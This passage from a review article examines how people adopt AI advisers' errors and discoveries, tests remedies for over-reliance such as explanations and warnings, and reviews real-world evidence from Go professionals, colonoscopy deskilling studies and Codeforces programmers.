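The researchers had also adjusted the task until people could learn the strategy but rarely discover it. In the first pilot study, participants failed to repeat the strategy even after seeing it, and in the second, only four of ten could reproduce it after written instructions. In the last pilot, nine of twenty copied it without error. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's discovery can spread under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that most discoveries will. Outside the laboratory, professional Go players have adopted moves from AI.

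### Why people keep both mistakes and discoveries

In both sets of experiments, people saw many examples that followed the same rule, and some applied it to new cases. People can infer a rule this way whether or not it is right. A student who sees ten 40% dark samples labelled positive sees examples as consistent as those of a player who watches a machine accept early losses on every network.

The experiments differed in what people could learn about the rule's results. Players in the network experiment saw everyone's scores and could choose the most successful player to copy. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the machine's strategy almost always disappeared if learners chose whom to copy at random. The medical students had no scores to compare. With scores, they would have seen that the AI was right 83% of the time and students working alone about 99% of the time, which would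 have been a good reason to copy another student.

However, even the adviser with the best score makes mistakes. Suppose an expert agent is right 95% of the time but always wrong about one rare type of case, and people working alone are right 85% of the time. Learners would be sensible to copy the agent. If they learned all its rules perfectly, their error rate would fall from 15% to 5%, but they would all make the same errors. A second opinion from someone who had learned from the same agent would not catch them.

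### Systematic and random errors

An adviser's accuracy does not show what people will learn from its mistakes, because that also depends on which cases it gets wrong. The tissue adviser mislabelled ten of 60 samples, all of them 40% dark, so every error supported the same false rule. If the ten errors had been spread at random, on average fewer than two of the ten 40% dark samples would have been mislabelled, and the chance of five or more would have been below 1%. Someone who learned the usual label for each type would then have learned the right rule, even though the adviser was wrong just as often.

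Random errors should therefore affect people's decisions less than systematic errors once the AI is gone, although they could mislead people just as often while the AI is in use. Systematic errors may be easier to handle when people get feedback, because a person who learns which type of case the AI gets wrong can overrule it in those cases.

The tissue experiments don't test this prediction, because none of them included an equally accurate adviser with random errors. In 2023, Vicente and Matute only suggested that systematic errors might affect people more than occasional random ones. Research by Glickman and Sharot may come closer to a test, since it compared a biased algorithm with a noisy one. Vicente and colleagues cite it as further evidence that people acquire an AI's biases. A direct test would give two groups equally accurate advisers, one with systematic errors and the other with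 random ones, and compare the errors each group then made without advice.

The lung-scan experiment by He and colleagues provides weaker evidence. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), which reports on the same experiment, scores how often novices made the same errors as each other. If training with the AI had taught them a shared mistake, this score should have risen. It was 41.3 for novices who had trained with the AI and then worked alone, compared with 47.1 for those who had never had it. But the AI-trained novices also made slightly fewer errors overall, which left fewer to share, and the comparison doesn't separate the AI's systematic errors from its random ones.

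### Missing feedback and short delays

The lack of feedback probably made people more likely to keep the tissue adviser's mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to an adviser's quality only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A doctor who repeats an AI's mistake may learn of it later from a biopsy or when the patient returns, but some errors are never discovered.

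The tissue experiments all tested people immediately after they used the AI. Nobody knows whether the false rule would last a day, so Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a longer break. The network experiment ran for five generations, but each person took part for about 14 minutes and passed the strategy on while it was still fresh, so it measured how well people transmit a discovery, not how long they remember it. Useful lessons from an AI can last longer in another setting. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology, and those people still did better than a control group two months later.

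The invented disease also makes it hard to estimate how large the effect would be in medicine. Real doctors have prior knowledge that could help them reject a false rule. But the students could see the right answer by comparing two colours, and many followed the AI anyway. In real diagnosis the evidence is often less clear, so a consistent mistake could be much harder to recognise.

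## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

The easiest way to stop people following wrong advice is to make them follow less advice overall, but they then lose some of the benefit of right advice. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If a remedy gets people to reject two more of the ten wrong answers but also three more of the 90 right ones, it prevents two errors and adds three, so they become less accurate even though their over-reliance has fallen. With this AI, a remedy reduces errors only if the rate at which people follow wrong advice falls by more than nine times as many percentage points as the rate at which they follow right advice.

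### Making people think before they see advice

Advice that appears together with a question may influence people before they have formed their own view. Cognitive forcing designs make people think first, for example by making them wait for the advice or commit to an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), the designs led people to follow wrong advice less often, but also correct advice less often. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

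Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested delayed advice with a real face-recognition model. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the model was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the model's verdict immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half.

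Participants asked for the AI's verdict on 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. When they asked, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but made more errors on pairs the AI had judged correctly. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same whether the verdict was optional or automatic.

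In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could also ask for the AI's rating of how similar the two faces were. They asked on 13% of the pairs, and on those pairs they followed the AI less and were less accurate. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice when they are unsure and ask for further details when they doubt the advice. The pairs they asked about were probably harder, which would lower accuracy whatever effect the rating had.

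The third experiment withheld advice more selectively. Its 86 participants answered first for some pairs, saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. For other pairs, they either saw the verdict straight away or got no advice. The table shows the share of final decisions that were wrong under each arrangement.

| Final errors | Advice straight away | Advice only after a disagreement |
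|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| **All errors** | **7.7%** | **6.8%** |

In this experiment, people who saw advice only after disagreeing with the AI kept more of the benefit of correct advice but made more final errors when the AI was wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude the opposite, that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Their conclusion rests partly on comparing how often people accepted the advice they saw. That comparison is misleading because this group's acceptance rate covers only the pairs on which they disagreed with the AI.

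When participants disagreed with the AI about a pair, they distinguished good advice from bad quite well, switching 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. The main weakness was in pairs that the participant and the AI had both got wrong, which account for 1.9 of the 2.8 percentage points in the table. Because the two agreed on these pairs, nothing prompted the participant to look again.

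The difference in total errors could be due to chance. In each arrangement, each person also saw only three pairs that the AI got wrong, so the figures for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice. Both arrangements were clearly better than no advice, but neither was much better than copying the AI, which would have produced errors on 7.5% of the pairs.

A larger experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion. People chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, with an AI that was right 71% of the time. Those who had to choose first gave the same answer as the AI in 59% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 58% for those who saw a similar explanation straight away. Accuracy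 was also nearly the same, at 57% and 56% respectively. But the people who had to choose first felt less competent and less free in their choices.

One possible reason is that, as with the reasoning puzzles, the AI's wrong suggestions were the answers people were most likely to give anyway. Someone who had already made the same mistake would have seen the suggestion as confirmation. Thinking first protects people from an adviser's errors only if they can reach a better answer on their own.

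### Explanations that make checking easier

In early experiments, explanations mostly failed to help people notice when an AI was wrong. In tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations tended to make people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this happened because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's written reasoning about a passage, a person still has to read the passage.

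In a test using mazes, participants had to work out which of four exits the path from the start led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in the medium ones. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. People therefore gained more by rejecting wrong advice than they lost by rejecting any right advice, although the researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis.

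A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took much more effort to follow. People relied on wrong advice more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. Larger payments for right answers also reduced over-reliance, as predicted by the theory that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit.

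The clearest explanation marked the rest of the path in blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted any of the three wrong suggestions the AI gave them. This suggests that people will readily reject advice once they can see that it is wrong, although a sample of 45 opportunities isn't strong evidence that the true acceptance rate is zero.

Such explanations are harder to produce for tasks other than mazes. A path through a wall is proof of an error, and the researchers could mark it because they knew the correct route. An explanation of a medical diagnosis usually lists the features that influenced the AI, and these may look reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong.

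Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested explanations of this more common kind in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Participants judged 12 cars with an AI's help, and about half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it would be right only half the time. They counted helpful switches, from a wrong answer to a right one, and harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one.

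Participants averaged 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones, so the AI made them slightly less accurate overall. Based on the published correlations, people with explanations each made about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones than people without them. The difference in harmful switches could be due to chance, which would produce a correlation at least this strong about 14% of the time.

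The stronger claim by Matschak and colleagues is that transparency reduces harmful switches through better scrutiny but increases them through greater trust. It comes from a statistical model of participants' ratings of the AI. People given explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the decision, and people with either view made more harmful switches. Among people who rated the AI's competence and responsibility similarly, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

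But participants gave these ratings after they had finished, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it. In the model, the overall link between transparency and switching was also almost the same for helpful switches (0.174) and harmful ones (0.173). This fits the earlier finding that explanations can make people follow more advice without helping them choose which advice to follow. It is weaker support for the idea that explanations mainly increase harmful switches.

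A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations to AI advice made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People may learn something from an explanation even if it doesn't change how much they over-rely on the AI. Most explanations only give reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation compares that choice with the one the person would have made.

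For example, Natalie, a fictional character in the 2025 exercise study, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the best choice is pilates. An ordinary explanation listed the ways pilates suited her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

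Buçinca and colleagues produced these explanations in four steps:

1. A model based on an expert's choices scored each exercise for the character, and the AI normally suggested the one with the highest score.
2. A second model, based on choices by members of the public, predicted the wrong answer that people were most likely to give.
3. The system compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the points on which they differed.
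4. GPT-4 turned these points into a short text.

The analysis included 628 people. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without the AI, then five more alone. The later scores in the table take account of how people did on the first five questions.

| Help on the 14 questions | Accuracy with help | Wrong suggestions followed | Later accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | – | 32% |
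| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive explanation after a first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with a likely mistake, raised later accuracy by eight percentage points over ordinary explanations, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. They did not significantly reduce accuracy while people had the AI. When the explanation compared the AI's choice with a randomly chosen exercise instead, later accuracy was 41%. This suggests that predicting the mistake helps, though the difference between the two kinds of comparison was not quite statistically significant.

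The comparison with people who had no AI is less informative, since they received no explanations to learn from. The researchers also excluded people who had AI help and scored below 20%, but describe no such rule for people without it. Comparisons between the types of explanation avoid both problems.

The explanations probably failed to reduce over-reliance because, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the system compared it with another wrong answer and never mentioned the right one. On questions where the AI was wrong, people with AI help scored only 14%, about what they would have scored by guessing, while people without it scored 29%. So even if a contrastive explanation teaches people when the AI is right, it can still mislead them when the AI is wrong.

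Participants took the test straight after practice, so how long the improvement lasts is unknown. The improvement was also uneven: after contrastive explanations, people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking reached 52%, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Warnings are easier to produce than good explanations. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments using their invented disease. In each, an AI always mislabeled one type of tissue sample, and people later classified samples without its help.

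In the first experiment, all 175 students read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors classify samples. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and another that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, every group read a sentence about how AI can help to reduce human error, and the warned groups then read a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased and make mistakes.

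The table shows error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment and message | With the AI | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second: no warning | 30% | 28% |
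| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment, but the same wording made almost no difference in the third while people had the AI. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. Such a warning may help a little, but not reliably.

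Vicente and Matute also conclude that it is better to tell people how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. The averages in the first experiment fit this conclusion, but the difference between the groups given these two figures was not statistically significant. Only the group told that 20% of recommendations were wrong did significantly better than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI phase. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song found that either figure made people less likely to accept advice, with no difference between the two.

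The results were more consistent after the AI was removed. In all three experiments, warned people made fewer of the inherited errors than unwarned people, by 9 to 14 percentage points. For the third experiment, Vicente and Matute emphasise that warned people did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while unwarned people did. This doesn't prove that the warning worked, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either. The main evidence for an effect is that the same pattern appeared in all three experiments.

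The warnings hardly changed how people classified the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, and the error rate on these was about 2% or less in every group. But people could see the right answer for themselves in this task, so the warnings were unlikely to make them reject correct advice. On a task that people find hard, a warning could lead them to replace correct advice with their own mistakes.

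Even with a warning, people in the third experiment misclassified just over 6% of all samples while they had the AI, about twice the rate of people who never had it.

### Adapting the help to the person and the question

The remedies so far treat every person and every question the same way. A system could instead choose the type of help each time. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used an earlier version of the exercise task, in which people chose between two sets of exercises. The system could give no help, an explanation without a suggestion, a suggestion with an explanation, or a suggestion only on request.

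The researchers first recorded 142 people making 24 decisions each with randomly chosen types of help. They then used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the actions that earn the most reward over time, to work out which type of help to give in each situation. A situation combined the topic of the question, what the person had already shown they knew, whether the AI's suggestion was right, and the person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The reward was:

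- reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

λ sets how much weight the system gives to learning versus right answers on the current question, from 0 (only right answers) to 1 (only learning).

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version that aimed for accuracy led to more accurate decisions than fixed types of help or the version that aimed for learning. People using it could outperform both the AI alone and people working alone, which happened in few of the other experiments. The version that aimed for learning produced more learning than the accuracy version only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

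The accuracy result depends on information that a real system would not have. Buçinca and colleagues told the system whether each AI suggestion was right instead of giving it an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The system could therefore learn to withhold wrong suggestions, which removes the opportunity for over-reliance. A real system would have to use the AI's own confidence, and would sometimes withhold right advice or show wrong advice.

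Learning was harder to improve partly because the data contained little information about it. With 64 possible situations and four types of help, the recordings averaged only about 13 decisions per combination. Each person also answered just one unassisted question per topic in each test. The researchers add that none of the available types of help reliably improved learning. Their contrastive explanations, published a year later, might have given the system a better option.

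In the recordings, people with a low need for cognition also rarely asked for help when it was given only on request. A design meant to encourage thought could therefore give these people correct advice less often without making them think harder.

### Which remedies improved accuracy

The best evidence of higher accuracy comes from the highlighted paths in large mazes and from the system that adapted its help. Both depended on information about whether a particular suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path let people check this easily, and the researchers gave the adaptive system this information. The general warning also reduced total errors in one experiment, from about 6% to 4% of all samples, but not when the researchers repeated the experiment.

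When people used cognitive forcing, as tested in 2021, or saw face-matching advice only on request, they followed fewer of the AI's mistakes but also missed more of its right answers, so they mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. When they saw advice only after disagreeing with the AI, they missed fewer right answers but made more of the same mistakes as the AI. Contrastive explanations didn't change over-reliance or accuracy while people had the AI, but people were better at the task afterwards.

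Trading one kind of error for another can still be worthwhile if the new errors do less harm. At a border checkpoint, for instance, letting through someone with another person's passport may be much worse than delaying an honest traveller. But over-reliance and under-reliance can each lead to either mistake. An officer who wrongly overrules the AI could let an impostor through as easily as stop an honest traveller, so a general reluctance to follow advice is a poor way to prevent the more serious mistake.

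## Records from real use: Go professionals, doctors and programmers

Most experiments last minutes or hours and have little at stake. Records of real work and competition cover months or years in which mistakes mattered to the people who made them, or to their patients. But researchers rarely decide who uses the AI, so a change in performance may have another cause. Professional Go, colonoscopy and competitive programming are useful cases because people in all three sometimes have to perform without AI.

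### How a program grades a Go move

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind published a paper about its method but did not release the program. In February 2017 an update made Leela the first publicly available program of superhuman strength. Many professionals now study with such programs, but tournaments ban them during play. Study at home therefore serves as the training phase and tournament games as the assessment phase.

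Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used a later program, Leela Zero, to grade professionals' moves. In each position, the program estimates the player's chance of winning after its own best move and after the move the player actually made. The difference measures how bad the move was:

- loss from a move = chance of winning after the program's best move − chance of winning after the player's move

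If the best move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player has lost three percentage points. The researchers graded the first 30 moves, 15 by each player, of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, for a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals.

Before the release in February 2017, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move and were improving by less than 0.01 points per quarter. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less per move, an improvement of 31%. The gain grew from around 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release to as much as 1.3 points later, as one would expect if people were gradually learning.

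Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Errors fell by 34%, from roughly one per player in every six openings to one in every nine. The largest single drop in a player's chance of winning shrank by 22%, from about 6.5 points to 5.1.

The program that graded these moves was much like the one the players learned from, so they could have raised their scores by playing more like it, whether or not that helps against people. Win rates are a more independent test, but professionals mostly play each other and can't all win more often, so win rates can only show whether some players gained on others. Players who were under 27 when Leela came out improved by about 0.2 points per move more than older players did, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. After adjusting for rank and other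 differences, Choi and colleagues estimated that younger players' chance of winning had risen by 2.4 percentage points. They could trace about a fifth of this rise to better opening moves. At least some of the improvement therefore seems to have been real, though younger players may also have gained on older ones for other reasons.

Nobody recorded how much each player studied with AI, so the researchers used age and nationality as rough substitutes. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was high, improved more than players in Japan. Players, especially young ones, also chose the program's top-rated move more often after 2017. This doesn't prove that they learned from AI, because anyone who plays better will agree more often with a very strong program, however they trained. But it is hard to think of another change in 2017 that would have affected young players most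 and Japanese players least.

Players at every level improved. The average loss per move fell by up to 49% among the weakest fifth of players and up to 45% among the top tenth, so the gap between them narrowed. Choi and colleagues describe research by Gaessler and Piezunka on early chess computers, which became available in Western Europe in 1977 and in the Soviet Union in 1989. Those machines were weaker than the best players and helped only players weaker than they were. Similarly, Go professionals did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far below their level, but they did improve with later programs that could beat them.

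### Whether the players only memorised moves

Professionals can prepare openings at home, so they may simply have memorised the program's moves. Some evidence fits this explanation. Younger players improved more than older ones, by an average of 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. These figures imply a difference of about 0.02 points per move after the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest instead that players have more to learn in the opening, because the board is nearly empty and positions are hardest to judge.

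Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested the memorisation theory on 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a different program, KataGo, to grade up to the first 60 moves of each game. Professionals' decisions had improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then became much better. The researchers checked three kinds of move that memorisation should not have improved:

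- **Moves that differed from KataGo's choice.** These made up about 60% of all moves, and they improved too.
- **Moves 21 to 50.** By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the records contained, yet players still made better moves.
- **Replies to an opponent who had just left the program's best line.** These also improved, although a player who had memorised only that line would have had no prepared answer.

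The second result is the most convincing because it is much harder to prepare for thousands of positions that have never occurred before than to memorise particular moves. A player could have memorised a move that KataGo ranks second, since another program may rank it first. Players can also prepare replies to common departures, because a program will show the best answer to any move they try. Memorisation probably explains part of the improvement, but players also seem to have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions.

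After AI arrived, players also became more willing to try new moves, leaving known sequences earlier in the game than the previous trend would predict. Their new moves also improved. Before AI, the first new move of a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' scale, and afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse. These results contradict the fear that copying AI would lead everyone to play the same few lines.

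The way professionals study may explain why they learned so much. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in interviews quoted by Choi and colleagues that he compares positions with the program's suggestions and studies how each move changes the chance of winning. Professionals used to replay games together and argue about which move had been the mistake. Now the program grades each move separately, so they are less likely to blame the wrong decision, which players in the naval war game seemed to do.

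### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths in the large intestine that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Missing an adenoma is an omission error, but the rate doesn't measure these errors directly, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed.

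AI usually raises this rate while it is in use. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference. But Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a much larger study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals found higher detection with AI among doctors of all skill levels.

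Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the same doctors work without the AI. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI for it. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the change with examinations without AI in the three months after it. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the following counts:

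| Examinations | With an adenoma found | Total | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 145 | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 186 | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points, and the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the AI caused the drop, it led to about six more patients in every 100 leaving an unassisted examination with no adenoma found.

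This would be deskilling in the strict sense, because the doctors already had the skill. It may happen because doctors get used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth and search less actively. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking them. A doctor with this habit may still know what an adenoma looks like.

But this before-and-after comparison included no similar clinics without AI, so it is unclear whether detection would have fallen anyway. The second period also ran further into winter, when different patients may have come for examinations.

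The measured differences between patients don't explain the fall in detection. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, which should have raised detection, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. From the raw counts, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.73 times the odds before. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the fall was slightly larger, with odds 0.69 times those before. Unmeasured differences could still matter. Zhou notes that it is unclear how the researchers selected patients for the comparison, and whether all those examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to go without it.

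The detection rate in examinations with AI is another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If AI had raised detection by about a fifth, as in the randomised trials, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 34%. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that the AI only partly made up for it, but the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

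Workload is another possible cause. The study included 795 examinations from before the change and 1,382 from after it, with and without AI. If the increase reflects busier clinics rather than how the researchers selected cases, doctors may have had less time for each patient. The published study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

The extra growths that doctors missed may also have been less dangerous ones. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate in both periods, about 0.06 per examination. They found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it. There is no sign of a harmful effect in these numbers, but they are too small to rule one out.

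*Augmentation or erosion?* sensibly classes evidence of this kind, from a single study open to other explanations, as a signal and not a demonstrated effect. If the effect is real, the trials that favour AI may have overstated how much it improves on ordinary practice. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that the doctors in those trials may have performed worse than usual without AI because they had been using it.

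### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the centre introduced AI improved even in the rooms without it, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change there.

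An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the AI's developers were on the research team. The editorial also says the Polish drop was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with that study, because all 19 of its doctors were highly experienced. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and this could hide a loss caused by the AI. Like the Polish study, the Japanese one had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

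*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found adenomas of 6 mm or more, and invasive cancers, significantly more often without AI. They found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so a difference this large might mean that more patients with cancer happened to be in the rooms without AI. Either way, the finding concerns performance while the AI is on, not deskilling.

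The most direct follow-up is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The seven less experienced doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies beforehand, and the other six more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

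| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI, while the experienced ones did not. Even so, the AI seems to have taught the less experienced group very little. More than half of the group's gain remained in the last phase, when its detection rate was 36.3%, but three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, and their rates had been among the lowest in the group. If every doctor had simply gone back to their original rate, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%.

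Pedersen and colleagues found no significant deskilling in either group. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the original odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely in Norway. But the plausible range for the Polish estimate is 0.53 to 0.89, so a smaller loss would fit both studies.

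The two studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. The Japanese results count somewhat against this explanation, since doctors there also worked both with and without AI and showed no decline. Another possibility is that the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a decline the Norwegian study could not have detected because it did not count growths under 5 mm.

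*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The later studies make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, but neither repeated the Polish comparison exactly. A better test would introduce AI at randomly chosen clinics, then compare examinations done without AI at those clinics and at the others.

### Programmers whose practice looks AI-assisted

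The doctors' records show when they had AI, but for people who practise at home, researchers often have to guess. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete in contests. The records run from 2018 to 2025, which covers the releases of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and of ChatGPT.

Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for three signs of it in users' practice. People who paste in AI-written code should solve more problems on the first try and need fewer attempts per solved problem. They should also resubmit less often within half an hour of a failure, partly because code they didn't write is hard to fix. Yao combined these signs into one score.

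Before AI was available, higher-rated users scored slightly lower on these signs, so the score does not seem simply to measure skill, even though good programmers also succeed on the first try. However, practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, with which AI struggled most, and absent on the easiest. Yao acknowledges that a gradual change in how people practise, unrelated to AI, could explain these facts as well as AI does, so the score is better described as a measure of AI-like practice than of AI use.

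Codeforces rates users by their contest results relative to other people's. Yao compared how much ratings rose after ChatGPT's release among 6,690 active users. Of these, 1,407 had also competed in the finals of an elite competition, either the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams or the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students. Both finals are supervised, and contestants can't use AI.

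Among the other 5,283 users, those with more AI-like practice improved less. Users who scored one standard deviation higher on AI-like practice gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300 for all users. The link was strongest among people who joined after Copilot's release and close to zero among those who joined before 2019. Among the elite competitors, those who scored one standard deviation higher gained only about four fewer points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

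Yao attributes this to people using AI in two ways that look the same in the records. Some let it solve the problems, while others use it for hints and explanations but still do the work themselves. Suppose 100 people have equally AI-like records, and half are learning while the other half are copying. As a group, they will improve slowly. If the 50 copiers then fail a qualifying round without AI, the remaining 50 will improve at a normal rate, even though the round hasn't changed how anyone practises.

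Consistent with this account, competitors at the university contest who had started after Copilot's release tended to be on higher-scoring teams if their practice had become more AI-like. However, the effect was only about 0.16 extra problems solved per standard deviation, on an average of 4.8. The sample was also only 67 people, and the scores were for teams of three, not individuals.

The contrast between elite competitors and everyone else depends on which users are included. To measure recent practice, Yao had to drop users who had practised too little, which removed 43% of the elite competitors but only 34% of the others. With a looser requirement, elite competitors whose practice was more AI-like also improved significantly less. Many elite competitors also have coaches and teammates, who could protect them from the effects of poor practice without any screening.

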